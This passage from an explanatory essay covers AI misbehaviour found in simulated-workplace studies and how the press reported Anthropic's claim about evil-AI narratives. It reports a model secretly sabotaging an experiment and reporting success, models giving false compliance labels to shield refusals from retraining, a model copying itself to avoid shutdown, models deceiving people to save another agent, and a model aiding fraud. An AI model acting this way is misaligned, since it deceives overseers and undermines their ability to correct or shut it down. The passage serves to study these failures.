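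In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues went looking for further failures in simulated workplaces. Little of what they found would make a good robot film:

- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that it thought would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. It secretly replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment did nothing, and reported success. It did something of this sort covertly in 11 of 20 runs.
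- OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing company to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors.
- Several Claude models gave false labels when they had to judge whether another AI had obeyed its instructions.
- Claude Opus 4.5 gave a frightened junior employee the evidence and the wording to raise a safety problem outside the company, after its own attempts to do so had failed.

The fraud is a case of people misusing an AI that is too obedient, which is the danger critics of the films have said people should worry about. In the other three cases, the AI defied somebody because of a moral objection, not to survive or rule.

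The false labels come closest to the older theory, in which Bostrom predicted that an intelligent agent would try to keep its goals from changing. In each transcript, an AI had refused an order on moral grounds, so the right label was "non-compliant". When the researchers said that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview marked the refusals as compliant 86% of the time. It did so only 17% of the time when they said that the "compliant" label would be used that way instead. This looks like a version of the behavior Bostrom predicted, although the goal was a decent one and the model being protected wasn't always Mythos Preview itself.

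One minor case does follow the old plot of an AI resisting shutdown. Lynch and colleagues told Gemini to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down, then had the operator begin shutting it down. Gemini's reasoning began with the need to back itself up. It copied its memory to a public site, and when the operator objected, it made a secret copy elsewhere.

Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Maybe me too’*, reports another study, in which researchers at two Californian universities gave seven models a task that would lead to the shutdown of a fellow AI agent. All seven deceived people or broke instructions to save it. Instrumental convergence does not easily explain this kind of loyalty unless the other agent is useful. Such loyalty is common in stories, but also in ordinary accounts of how colleagues treat each other.

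These results show that films are a poor guide to the range of possible failures. The results can't show which failures are most common, because Lynch and colleagues searched for interesting cases and adjusted the scenarios until they found some. The blackmail tests had the same bias in the other direction. Researchers learn about the kind of failure they write into a scenario, whether that is resistance to shutdown or office fraud.

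### How the press reported the claim

Anthropic's post about evil AI on the internet got far more attention than the experiments behind it. Leistner's headline called stories "responsible" for the blackmail, although the post mentioned only "internet text" and introduced the claim with "We believe". Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reported that the company had "traced" the pattern back through several layers of analysis. The Next Web (2026) wrote that "Claude did what the stories said it would do". Felton's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Thinks Their Chatbot Chooses Evil*, presented its claim as Anthropic's belief.

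Other writers interpreted the claim to fit opinions they already had. Futurism accused Anthropic of blaming humanity for its own product. Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* treated it as a reason to value a positive view of the world. Its author had raised the possibility of self-fulfilling misalignment in an earlier column, which he says drew mainly hostility. Elon Musk asked whether it was all the fault of Yudkowsky, who has spent years warning about AI, and then added, "Maybe me too."

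Writers still usually present the subject through fiction. Common Dreams' *AI Shutdown Resistance* (November 2026) introduced it through HAL and warned that real AI may be harder to switch off. A year and a half earlier, Fortune (2025) had complained that "fear-mongering headlines about an evil AI" were not very useful, while praising the kind of openness Anthropic had shown about test results.

Such coverage is itself text about evil AI, and developers may train later models on it. Kutasov and colleagues tested models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail tests, so that the models couldn't have read about Kyle. Newer models may well have read about him, and could have learned both that an AI in this position blackmails people and that the situation is a test.
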